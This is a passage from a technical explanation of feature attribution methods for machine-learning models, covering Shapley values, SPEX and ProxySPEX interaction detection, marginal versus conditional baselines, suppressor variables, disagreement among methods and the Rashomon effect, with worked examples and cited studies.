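The common remedy is to group the inputs into fewer features. A colour photograph with 150,528 inputs can be divided into 48 squares on a 6 × 8 grid, and a 3,000-word article into perhaps 150 sentences. If the photograph's output is 1, the average share is about 0.02 per square, compared with 0.000007 per input, so a given sampling error matters much less.

The choice of unit can change how much credit Shapley values give to the same text. Suppose a model multiplies ten on/off inputs, one for each word of a review, so that the output is 1 only if all ten words are present. Nine of the words are in the first sentence and one is in the second. With words as the units, each word has a Shapley value of 0.1, so the first sentence gets 0.9 in total. With sentences as the units, each sentence gets 0.5 because both are necessary. Both calculations are correct, so a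 report that one sentence "accounts for 90%" of a decision means little unless it names the unit. Integrated gradients give the first sentence 0.9 with either unit, because all the words change together along the line from baseline to input.

Grouping also hides whatever happens inside a group. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", which looks odd because both words are negative. Scoring "never fails" as a unit gives one positive score, which makes sense, but the analyst has to know in advance that the two words belong together. Dividing an image into squares has the opposite problem, because one square may combine unrelated things, such as the dog's ear and the fence behind it.

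Some attribution methods for language models score paragraphs first, then sentences or words. This saves many model runs, but a first pass that discards low-scoring paragraphs can drop two that repeat the same decisive fact.

### Why raw gradients become noisy

Computing gradients doesn't require evaluating subsets of features, since one backward pass gives a slope for every pixel. In a deep network, however, the slope at a point may hold only in a tiny neighbourhood. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at kinks, and each additional layer can add more kinks.

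An artificial network with one input shows how quickly the folds can multiply. Two ReLU units can compute a tent, a function that rises from 0 to 1 with slope +2 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 with slope −2 as x goes from ½ to 1. Feeding the output into a second copy produces two tents with slopes of +4 and −4. Ten copies in sequence produce 512 tents, and the slope switches between +1,024 and −1,024 about every 0.001. The gradient is +1,024 at x = 0.5003 and −1,024 at x = 0.5013, although the output stays between 0 and 1.

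Trained networks are much less extreme, but they have the same ingredients and thousands of inputs. Two neighbouring pixels that play nearly the same role can get slopes of opposite sign, which makes a saliency map look speckled. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients reduce the speckle by averaging slopes over many points, which cancels much of the fluctuation, but they need tens or hundreds of passes instead of one.

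### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Complete, symmetric methods cannot distinguish AND from OR with one score per feature. A score for the pair can:

interaction = f(both) − f(only the first) − f(only the second) + f(neither)

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. A positive interaction means the features' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means their effects overlap. The lender's product rule gives 48 − 42 − 40 + 35 = +1, which is the joint point that the single-feature methods had to divide between the two features.

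With more than two features, the interaction between a pair depends on the state of the others. In the review with six hostile words, any one of them is enough. If any of the other four words is present, removing one or both of a pair changes nothing, so the pair's interaction is 0. If all four are absent, it is −1. Interaction scores therefore average over the states of the other features. If all 16 states of the other four words count equally, as in the Banzhaf interaction index, the score is −1/16. The Shapley interaction index uses different weights.

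*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* computes scores for pairs of features by applying integrated gradients twice, first to the model and then to each feature's attribution, which is itself a function of the inputs. This produces a table with a row and a column for each feature. Each row adds up to that feature's ordinary attribution, and the whole table adds up to the change in output. For AND, all four entries are 0.25. For OR, written as the smooth function x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, each feature gets 0.75 with itself and −0.25 with the other. Every row sums to 0.5 in both cases, but the entry shared by the two features is positive for AND and negative for OR. In a test on eight features with known interactions, a model fitted to 500 noisy examples gave pair and triple scores that matched the true structure.

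Eight features form 28 pairs, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. False top ranks also get worse, because the highest of 499,500 zero-effect pairs would lie on average about 4.7 standard errors above zero. According to Kang and colleagues, existing interaction indices check every combination up to a chosen size and become impractical beyond about 20 features.

### SPEX

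Kang and colleagues designed SPEX (Spectral Explainer) to find large interactions among about 1,000 features without checking every combination. It relies on a Fourier representation of the model. Write sᵢ = −1 when feature i is present and sᵢ = +1 when it is absent. Any function of on/off features is then a sum of products of these signs, with one coefficient for each subset of the features:

AND = ¼ − ¼s₁ − ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂

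OR = ¾ − ¼s₁ − ¼s₂ − ¼s₁s₂

The two functions have the same single-feature coefficients and opposite pair coefficients. Multiplying each pair coefficient by 4 gives the interactions +1 and −1. Simple formulas also convert the coefficients into Shapley values and the other common scores.

A text of 1,000 words has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients, but SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero, a property called *sparsity*. Finding the large ones is like decoding a message from a noisy radio channel.

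1. Choose 256 masks (patterns of words to hide) by a random rule and run the model on each. A Fourier transform turns the 256 outputs into 256 sums, or bins. Every coefficient of the full model falls into exactly one bin.
2. If only about a hundred coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them. To identify it, reverse a chosen set of words in every mask, so that hidden words reappear and visible ones disappear, and run the model again. The sign of the coefficient flips if its interaction includes an odd number of the reversed words. For example, the coefficient of "never" and "fails" flips if the set contains only "never", but not if it contains both.
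3. Repeat with other sets, about 5 × log₂(n) in all. The pattern of flips identifies the words in the interaction. The sets come from an error-correcting code, so the answer survives a few wrong signs caused by small coefficients in the same bin.
4. Subtract the identified coefficients from the bins, which may leave another large one alone in its bin, and continue until no more appear.

SPEX does this with three independent sets of bins. It needs 43,008 model runs for inputs of 974 to 1,992 features. For 8 to 11 features it needs 16,128, more than the 2,048 possible subsets of 11 features, so the method makes sense only for long inputs.

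Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier from 2019, and on two question-answering datasets with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from 2024. They measured how well each method's simplified model predicted the original model's output under 10,000 random masks. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average output, and a negative score is worse.

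| Dataset | Unit | Number of features | SPEX | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | Words | 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | Words | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | Words | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several articles) | Sentences | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

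SPEX beat the single-feature methods in every row, though its lead over LIME on film reviews fell from 0.21 at around 100 words to 0.12 at over 1,000. An index that checks every pair of features did about as well as SPEX where this was still feasible, scoring 0.59 to SPEX's 0.57 on HotpotQA with 32 to 63 sentences. Kernel SHAP did poorly because Shapley values are designed to divide up the output for the full input, not to predict the output under random masks. Sampling error may also have contributed.

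The sparsity assumption fit the film reviews well. For those over 1,024 words, SPEX kept an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

An altered trolley problem shows what interactions can add to single-word scores. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, yet GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. Kernel SHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. Their explanation is plausible for this one prompt,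 but testing it would take many more altered puzzles.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are practical for DistilBERT but not for a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number about tenfold by adding a second assumption, that large interactions are *hierarchical*. If three words have a large joint effect, some of the pairs and single words among them usually have large effects too. They checked this on 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task by taking the interactions with the largest coefficients and removing one feature at a time from each. Over 80% of the resulting smaller interactions were also among those with the largest coefficients.

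ProxySPEX approximates the network with decision trees because trees are easy to explain. It runs the network on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs, with each small tree correcting the errors of the ones before it. It then computes the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. At each split, half the sum of the two branches gives the terms without the splitting feature, and half their difference gives the terms with it. The resulting explanation is exact for the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the fit of the full set.

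| Dataset | Features | Number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Words | 256–512 |
| DROP | Words | 256–512 |
| HotpotQA | Sentences | 64–128 |
| MS-COCO (captioned photographs) | Image patches and caption words | 60–85 |

Butler and colleagues allowed each method between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, or about 5,000 to 20,000 for a text of 300 words. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model without interactions. SPEX needed close to the maximum number of runs to match the linear model. Running time fell by less than the number of runs did, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model. The tests used only 20 reviews and 50 examples from each of the other datasets. The Llama models listed for the question-answering tasks are different in the paper's main text and appendix.

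The method applies to anything that can be switched on and off. Butler and colleagues used it on the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, the parallel units that carry out the attention step. Working with three layers (96 heads) at a time, they measured the model's accuracy on American history questions with 5,000 random selections of heads switched off. These measurements took about two and a half hours on one processor. Keeping the heads that ProxySPEX selected gave higher accuracy than keeping those chosen by the linear model or the best random selection. With only 111 test questions, however, each accuracy figure has a standard error of four to five percentage points, so small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

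In the largest application of ProxySPEX, the items were the 50,000 training images of an image classifier. An earlier project had already trained 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the images, and ProxySPEX used those results to find pairs of images that were redundant or complementary. The evidence for these pairs is mostly that the redundant ones look alike.

### When interactions are not sparse

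SPEX needs bins that contain only one large coefficient. If thousands of coefficients are large, nearly all of the 256 bins contain several, and the search cannot start. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail in this case.

ProxySPEX can fail even when interactions are few, if they are not hierarchical. Consider an output that is 1 when an odd number of five features are present. No group of four or fewer of these features predicts the output, so no first split improves a tree's fit more than another. Butler and colleagues built a test function from ten random groups of five features with no smaller effects, and the boosted trees fitted it poorly. An analyst can detect this failure by checking the trees' predictions on masks they were not trained on. If the predictions are bad, she should disregard the interactions.

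That check can miss redundancy. Suppose a long review contains 20 hostile words, any one of which is enough for the classifier to label it hostile. This function has over a million Fourier coefficients, and all except the constant have the same size, about one millionth. The output changes only when a mask hides all 20 words, and there is only about a 2% chance that any of 20,000 random masks does so. The trees would almost certainly learn that the output is always "hostile", predict nearly every new mask correctly and give each word a score of zero, although each word's Shapley value is 0.05 with a fully masked text as the baseline.

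This happens because the check measures the average fit over random masks, while the attribution concerns one input. Morales derives a limit on how far a Shapley value can move when an analyst drops small coefficients. The limit is the typical size of the error over random masks times a factor that depends on the number and order of the dropped terms. With nearly all terms dropped, the factor is about 70 for 20 on/off features and over 10¹⁴⁷ for 1,000. If the dropped terms are negligible, real errors should be far smaller than this worst case, but a good average fit cannot guarantee that for long inputs.

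## Missing features and correlated features

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all compare a model's output with and without some of its features. But most models can't run with missing inputs. The lender's formula needs a number for income, and an image network needs a brightness for every pixel. The analyst therefore has to choose replacement values, and her choice affects the attributions.

### Choosing a replacement

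The lender with the AND rule approves applicants who have both a steady job and a clean record. If half of past applicants had both and half had neither, the Shapley values for an applicant with both depend on what replaces the missing features, as follows.

| Replacement for missing features | Average output with both replaced | Steady job | Clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
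| Mean of each feature | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Whole past records, drawn at random | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each feature drawn from a separate record | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Replacing missing features with zero compares the applicant with someone who has neither qualification. Replacing them with the mean compares her with someone who has half a job and half a clean record, which is impossible. Drawing whole records from the data compares her with the real mix of applicants, half of whom the lender approves anyway, so there is less to explain. Drawing each feature separately creates applicants with only one qualification, who don't exist in the data. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the same data to show that even the total divided among the features differs between the last two methods. It is 0.5 with whole records and 0.75 with separate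 draws.

On images, the baseline can determine which colours can receive any credit. Suppose a model measures contrast by subtracting the left pixel's brightness from the right pixel's, with black as 0 and white as 1. If the left pixel is black and the right one is white, the output is 1.

| Baseline | Left pixel (black) | Right pixel (white) |
|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | 1 |
| All white | 1 | 0 |
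| All mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The output is 0 for all three baselines, so the attributions in each row add up to the same total. Integrated gradients multiply the average slope by x − x′, so a black pixel gets zero attribution with a black baseline, whatever the model computes. Occlusion and Shapley values also give it zero, because replacing black with black changes nothing. If a classifier recognises a panther by its black coat, a heat map with a black baseline assigns zero attribution to the blackest parts of the coat.

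If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, the method instead misses smooth areas. A clear sky looks much the same after blurring, so it gets almost no credit, even if the classifier used its colour to recognise a beach. Sampling baselines from other photographs avoids ruling out credit for any one colour, but the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each sample, and averaging the attributions hides how much they vary.

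Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as an advantage. A refused applicant can't change her age, so they suggest a baseline with the same age. Age then gets zero attribution, and all the attribution goes to features she could change. This baseline is sensible for advising the applicant, but it would hide the role of age from a regulator. They accept that choosing a baseline takes thought, and they suggest averaging over many when no single one is compelling.

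### Inputs unlike the training data

Replacing features can also produce inputs that would never occur. With a black baseline, integrated gradients uses dimmed copies of the photograph, while Shapley values use copies with black pixels scattered through them, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic. Training a network on ordinary photographs does little to ensure sensible outputs on either kind of image. If the score for "dog" falls when a black square covers the ear, the cause may be the missing ear or the strange black square.

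In tabular data, the problem is easiest to see when one column is calculated from others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a third feature x₃ = x₁ · x₂. For the input (2, 3, 6), keeping the first two values and taking the third from another record might produce (2, 3, −0.5), where the third value is no longer the product of the first two. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, but its outputs on them are still used to calculate the attribution.

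Suppose x₃ equals x₁ · x₂ in every possible record, and one program returns x₃ while another returns x₁ · x₂. They give the same output on all of these records, so no test on real data can distinguish them. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has an average of zero, then for a record where x₃ = 6, Shapley values that fill in missing features from random records are (0, 0, 6) for the first program and (3, 3, 0) for the second. This difference is useful to someone who wants to know which columns a program uses, but arbitrary to someone who wants to know what it has learned about the data.

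Model builders can also exploit unrealistic inputs to deceive people. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real records but behave differently on the odd mixtures of feature values that Kernel SHAP generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

There are two main ways to average over missing features. The *marginal* method takes their values from randomly chosen records, regardless of the features it keeps:

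v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest from random records

This breaks the correlation between the known and the missing features, though the missing ones stay correlated with each other because they come from the same record. The *conditional* method averages only over cases that match the known features:

v(S) = average of f(X) over cases where X_S = x_S

For example, if an applicant has a high income, the marginal method may replace her savings with a student's, while the conditional method replaces them with another high earner's.

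The two agree when features are independent. A model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, f = x₁, shows how they differ otherwise. Both features are standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) with correlation ρ, and both equal 1 in the case in question.

| Known features | Marginal average output | Conditional average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
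| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | ρ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. When x₂ = 1, x₁ is probably high too, and for normal variables its expected value is ρ. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values.

- Marginal: x₁ gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and x₂ gets 0.
- Conditional: x₁ gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − ρ) = 1 − ρ/2, and x₂ gets ½(ρ − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ρ/2.

At ρ = 0.9, the conditional attributions are 0.55 and 0.45, so a feature that has no effect on the output receives nearly half the total attribution.

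### The case for each method

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider that result wrong. They distinguish a real person's features from the numbers someone enters into a program. A person's income and savings affect each other, but typing a different income into the lender's software doesn't change the savings field. They argue that because the inputs cause the output, an explanation should set some inputs by hand and let the rest vary as they normally do, which gives the marginal average. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional average and treated the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues reply that the marginal average is the right one, and that computing the conditional average more accurately would make SHAP worse. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, also uses causal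 arguments to reject the conditional method.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) had set out to make that improvement in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They held that v(S) should be the best guess at the model's output given only the features in S. In the example, someone who knows that x₂ = 1 would guess 0.9, so x₂ does carry information about the output. *shapr* (2025), on the software package that grew out of this work, still defends this approach on the ground that a model's output on implausible combinations of features has little practical relevance.

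The conditional method also avoids the arbitrary difference in attributions between the two programs with x₃ = x₁ · x₂. It gives (1, 1, 4) for both because it uses only inputs that can occur, and the programs have the same outputs on those inputs.

Both sides ran experiments, but each measured error against its own definition. Aas and colleagues simulated three correlated features and treated the conditional values as the truth. In a linear model with normal features, Kernel SHAP did worse than all their alternatives once the correlation passed 0.05. Janzing and colleagues treated weight × (value − average) as the truth, which is the marginal answer for a linear model. They repeatedly drew four features at random from a set of 561 smartphone motion measurements and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal method came closer to their definition of the truth.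 These results show that the methods give different answers when features are correlated, but they can't show which definition is better.

The divergence can be large enough to reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' account activity, then sorted the correlated features into 12 groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk the most according to their conditional method but lowered it the most according to Kernel SHAP.

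### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues defend both methods, describing marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data". Their loan experiment, in which applicants reset their features to the average, favoured the marginal method. In another experiment, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by average attribution. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

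Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. If it drops a true gene, the marginal method gives that gene zero, while the conditional method gives it part of the credit of the gene that was kept. Changing the model gave a similar benefit. With Elastic Net, a form of regression that spreads weight over correlated features, marginal values found more true genes than they had with Lasso. Elastic Net took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation had taken six hours. A biologist might therefore do better to choose a suitable model before considering the attribution method.

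Chen and colleagues also fitted a linear model to health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the list of features to explain, the conditional method gave it credit and reduced the credit of the others. They point out that this could help reveal a model's indirect dependence on a feature that its designers deliberately left out, although a simple table of correlations could do so too. But a chart of the results doesn't show which features the model uses.

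Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. Seven of its ten features had a weight of zero, but the conditional method still gave them credit. Their more damaging criticism is that when the method relies on exact matches in the training data, it can give all features equal attributions, whatever the model does. For example, an applicant with an income of 43,217 may be the only one in the file with that exact figure. If all her values are unique, knowing any one of them leaves her own record as the only match. The first feature in every order then receives the whole difference from the average, and each feature comes first equally often. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the results then depend on how near a match has to be.

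Attributions also depend on which features are included. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each with an average of zero and a value of 1 for the case in question. Each gets an attribution of 0.5. By the formulas Kumar and colleagues derive, adding a column that copies B changes the conditional attributions to 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and its copy. B's combined share falls from a half to a third, although the model's output is the same for every record. The marginal method gives the copy zero if the model doesn't use it, and the attributions for A and B stay the same.

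The same issue weakens one of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections. In their example, the conditional attributions for the sum of two models differ from the sum of the two models' attributions. They explain each model using only the feature it depends on, but explain the sum using both features. With the same list of features for all three models, conditional averages add up across models, and so do the attributions.

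Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance, because the marginal method requires running the model on unrealistic inputs and the conditional method requires a model of how all the features are related. They discuss Frye and colleagues' proposal to average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. A copy known to derive from B would then receive zero attribution, but this approach requires causal knowledge that the analyst may not have.

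For explaining a particular lender's decision, the marginal method seems the better default, since a feature that doesn't affect the model's output can't be the reason for a refusal. The analyst should still check a sample of the mixed records for absurd ones. In high dimensions, the marginal method is often the only practical choice. Aas and colleagues based one version of the conditional method directly on similar records, but it worked well only when a few features were known. Beyond about three, they preferred to assume a particular shape for the data. To use the conditional method on a photograph with 150,528 inputs, an analyst would need a model that can fill in the missing parts, and the attributions would then depend on that model too. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), the conditional method also doesn't prevent rankings from changing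 after retraining, at least for features with equal causal effects.

### Suppressor variables

Neither method solves the problem of suppressor variables, such as age when a model uses it to correct a blood pressure reading. The earlier model f = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, recovers the target y by subtracting the disturbance d. Here y and d are assumed to be independent and standard normal. If y = 1 and d = 2, the features are 3 and 2 and the output is 1.

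| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional | 1.25 | −0.25 |

The marginal values are weight × value, because both features average zero. The conditional values depend on the best guess of y from the features known so far. That guess is 1.5 from x₁ = 3 alone, since y and d vary equally and each accounts for half of x₁ on average. It is 0 from x₂ alone and 1 from both features. So x₁ adds 1.5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, while x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second. The conditional method is supposed to be true to the data, but it gives nonzero credit to x₂, which has no association with the target.

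This is the central criticism that Haufe, Wilming and their colleagues make of attribution methods. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), Wilming and colleagues showed in 2022 and 2023, by experiment and by proof, that several popular methods systematically assign importance to suppressors, even in linear problems.

*Feature salience* (2026) applies the argument to watermarks on images. Suppose a photo agency stamps its logo on pictures of cats and dogs at random, and a classifier uses the logo's pixels to correct for the brightness it adds nearby. The logo gets credit even though it is unrelated to the animal, and the model may do just as well on pictures without it. The logo would also get credit if most cat pictures had it and the model had learned to use it as a shortcut. Attributions alone can't distinguish the two situations, so to avoid mistaking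 the first for the second, an engineer has to check whether the logo is more common on one kind of animal.

However, x₂ is necessary for accurate prediction. The model predicts y perfectly from both features, but the best prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5, half the variance of y. Deleting x₂ as irrelevant would therefore halve the variance that the model explains.

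*cc-Shapley* (2026) raises the related objection that judging features one at a time can miss information that they contain only in combination. For example, a target might be 1 when exactly one of two coin flips comes up heads. Neither flip alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A rule that credits only features individually associated with the target would give both flips zero and leave the prediction unexplained. This is another reason not to define attribution by such a rule.

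### Recent remedies for suppressors

For linear models, a known correction replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the example with the disturbance, the covariances are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the suppressor x₂ gets a weight of zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* proposes PatternLocal, which extends this correction to nonlinear models. It fits a linear approximation around one input, using LIME, Kernel SHAP or gradients, then converts the approximation's weights in a similar way. PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than other methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark where the important features are known. The comparison involved extensive tuning on the benchmark, which would be harder on real data because nobody knows which features are suppressors.

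The correction removes credit from features that the model uses but that are unrelated to the target, but it also gives credit to unused features that are related to the target. For the model f = x₁ with ρ = 0.9, the covariances with the output are 1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, so x₂ gets almost as much credit as x₁, even though x₁ alone determines the output. Covariances are useful to a scientist looking for associations, but they would be a poor basis for a letter explaining why a model refused someone's application.

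*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* tests a different approach, transforming the data so that the features are uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues had suggested looking for independent factors to resolve their dilemma, since marginal and conditional values agree when features are independent. But many transformations remove correlation. One turns x₁ and x₂ into y and d, which solves the example completely. Another keeps the new features as close as possible to the old ones and produces (2y + d)/√5 and (2d − y)/√5. The model then needs both features to recover y, and the second, which was originally a pure disturbance, is now associated with the target.

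*cc-Shapley* instead gives a causal explanation for the credit that x₂ receives. Both y and d affect x₁, which makes x₁ a *collider*, a variable with two separate causes. The causes of a collider become associated once its value is known. If x₁ = 3, then learning that d = 2 shows that y = 1, even though d on its own gives no information about y. On this view, the credit that x₂ receives is *collider bias*, a familiar source of false associations in statistics, and measuring the importance of several features together requires knowing how they are causally related. A doctor may be able to diagram those relationships for a dozen medical measurements, but could hardly do so for the pixels of a scan.

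## Why rankings change with the method and with retraining

Two analysts can explain the same loan refusal correctly and still rank the features differently. This can happen when they apply different attribution methods to one model, or the same method to two models that predict equally well.

### Different methods on one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one thought score sizes could not be compared across methods, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of an output. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

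Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures, which the lender's weighted sum can illustrate. Its gradient is 0.5 for income, 0.3 for repayment history and −0.2 for debt. The refused applicant's attributions, compared with people who just passed, are −6 for income, 0 for repayment history and −2 for debt. Income ranks first by absolute value in both lists, but repayment history is second in the gradient and debt is second in the attributions. The first four measures below use the top two features from each list.

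| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both lists | 1/2 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/2 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two full rankings | 0.5 |
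| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

Both lists are correct, because the gradient measures sensitivity while the attributions divide up the applicant's shortfall. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that either method has failed.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on older models. On a neural network trained on criminal records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on German credit records with 20 features. On news sentences, with words as features, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words.

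Part of this trend follows from the number of features alone. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement on the criminal records could not fall below 0.6. Two random rankings of a 44-word sentence would share about a quarter of their top 11 words and put only 2% of them in the same position. The news results are poor, but a rank agreement of 0.1 is still several times better than chance.

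The gradient methods also differ in what they measure. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient × input and integrated gradients measure attribution. On the criminal records, the methods within each pair agreed closely, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the same prediction to people who work with machine learning. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked how they would choose between them, participants gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know in 86% of responses. They chose Kernel SHAP most often, but this isn't evidence that its explanations were right.

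*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting engineers control, during training, how much attribution methods disagree about a model. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because methods that share a flaw will agree too.

### Preferences for words and positions

A method might also score certain words or positions highly regardless of the task. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested this by generating sequences of 20 tokens (here, words or punctuation marks) and labelling them at random, so that a text classifier had nothing to learn. One of their three datasets contained only full stops and commas. They trained BERT, an older language model, and ModernBERT, its 2024 successor, with ten random seeds each, and recorded the token that each attribution method scored highest.

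Kamp and colleagues expected the top token to fall equally often in each of the 20 positions when the labels were random. They measured departures from this even spread with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The results for full stops and commas were as follows.

| Method | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 |
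| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Partition SHAP (a version that groups features) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |

On ModernBERT, the gradient very often ranked the first token in the sequence highest. The top-ranked tokens under integrated gradients were spread more evenly over positions, but they were full stops more often than commas.

Averaged over methods, the newer model, ModernBERT, had less position preference than BERT on two of the datasets and the same on the third, but more preference for particular tokens on all three. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, though a comparison of two models is weak evidence for that.

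In all six combinations of dataset and model, the method that differed most from the others also had the least even spread over positions. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that outlying explanations may be less reliable. But the link between disagreement and uneven spread partly results from the measure itself, because if most methods lie close to an even spread, any method far from it will also be far from them.

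An uneven spread also does not prove that a method misdescribes the model. A network trained on random labels still computes something, and its output may be most sensitive to the first token. The comparison does show that switching methods on the same network can systematically change which parts of the input appear to matter.

Position preferences were much weaker when the text contained a real signal. In this more natural test, the classifiers had to detect statements of cause and effect. Each input joined three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and every set of three appeared in all six possible orders. If the same sentence dominated the prediction in every order, the top token would fall in the first, middle and last positions equally often. Both models classified almost perfectly, with F1 scores above 0.98. BERT's top tokens fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially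 for non-causal inputs. ModernBERT showed almost no position preference on non-causal inputs, but on causal ones the distance from an even spread ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP.

### Equally good models

Rankings can also change between models when the method stays the same. Suppose a lender has two nearly identical features, x₁ for income from payslips and x₂ for income from bank deposits, both scaled to an average of zero. One model returns x₁, another returns x₂, and a third returns their average. For an applicant with a value of 1 on both features, all three return 1. The marginal Shapley values for (x₁, x₂) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), each correct for its model.

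Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the *Rashomon set* as every model in a chosen class whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model:

Rashomon set = {f in the class : error(f) ≤ error(reference) + ε}

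They measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling it, which means replacing its value with one from another random record:

model reliance = error with the feature scrambled ÷ ordinary error

A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the model's error. The ratio measures how much the model's overall accuracy depends on the feature, not the feature's share of one output. *Model class reliance* is the range from the lowest to the highest ratio among models in the Rashomon set.

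For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are exact copies with variance 1, and the outcome equals their shared value plus noise with variance 1. The class contains the models w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, with w between 0 and 1. Each has a mean squared error of 1. Scrambling x₁ adds 2w² to the error, so the reliance on x₁ is 1 + 2w².

| Model | Reliance on x₁ | Reliance on x₂ | Reliance on both, scrambled together |
|---|---|---|---|
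| x₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of x₁ and x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 | 3 |

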